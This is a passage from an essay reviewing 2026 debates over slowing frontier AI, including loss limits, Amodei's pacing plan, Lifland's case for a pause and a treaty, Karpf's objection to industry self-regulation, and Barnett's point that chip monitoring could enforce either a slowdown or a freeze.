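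The limits on pretraining loss that Pachocki (2026) proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* have a similar problem. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general measure of ability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. A company that had reached the limit could therefore keep improving its models in other ways, or use the time to find better training methods.

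Companies would lose much less money under these proposals than under a freeze, since they could still sell a better model every few months and pay for their data centres. The proposals would also offer much less protection. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the size of the risk depends on how people build AI, and he rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, and he thinks the benefits are too great to give up.

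In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) welcomes the plan but thinks it would leave the risk far too high. He believes that making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower progress, much longer than America's lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate an agreement. He suggests the MIRI treaty as one of two models for it. If the talks failed, he would resume research as slowly as the United States could without losing to China.

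Other critics distrust the people proposing a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that competition for money makes AI more dangerous, but doesn't think the industry should regulate itself. He was writing about Amodei's September essay, at a time when Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and preparing to sell shares. A company in that position has an obvious interest in rules that slow everyone down equally. That interest is a good reason to let someone else write and enforce the rules, though it doesn't make them wrong.

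Barnett points out that a government needs much the same equipment to slow AI research as to stop it, because in both cases it has to know where the chips are and what they are doing. If governments built that system to enforce a 90-day wait, they could later use it to enforce a freeze. A treaty that started with a complete halt would be much harder to carry out, because governments would have to find every large cluster of chips in the world within four months.
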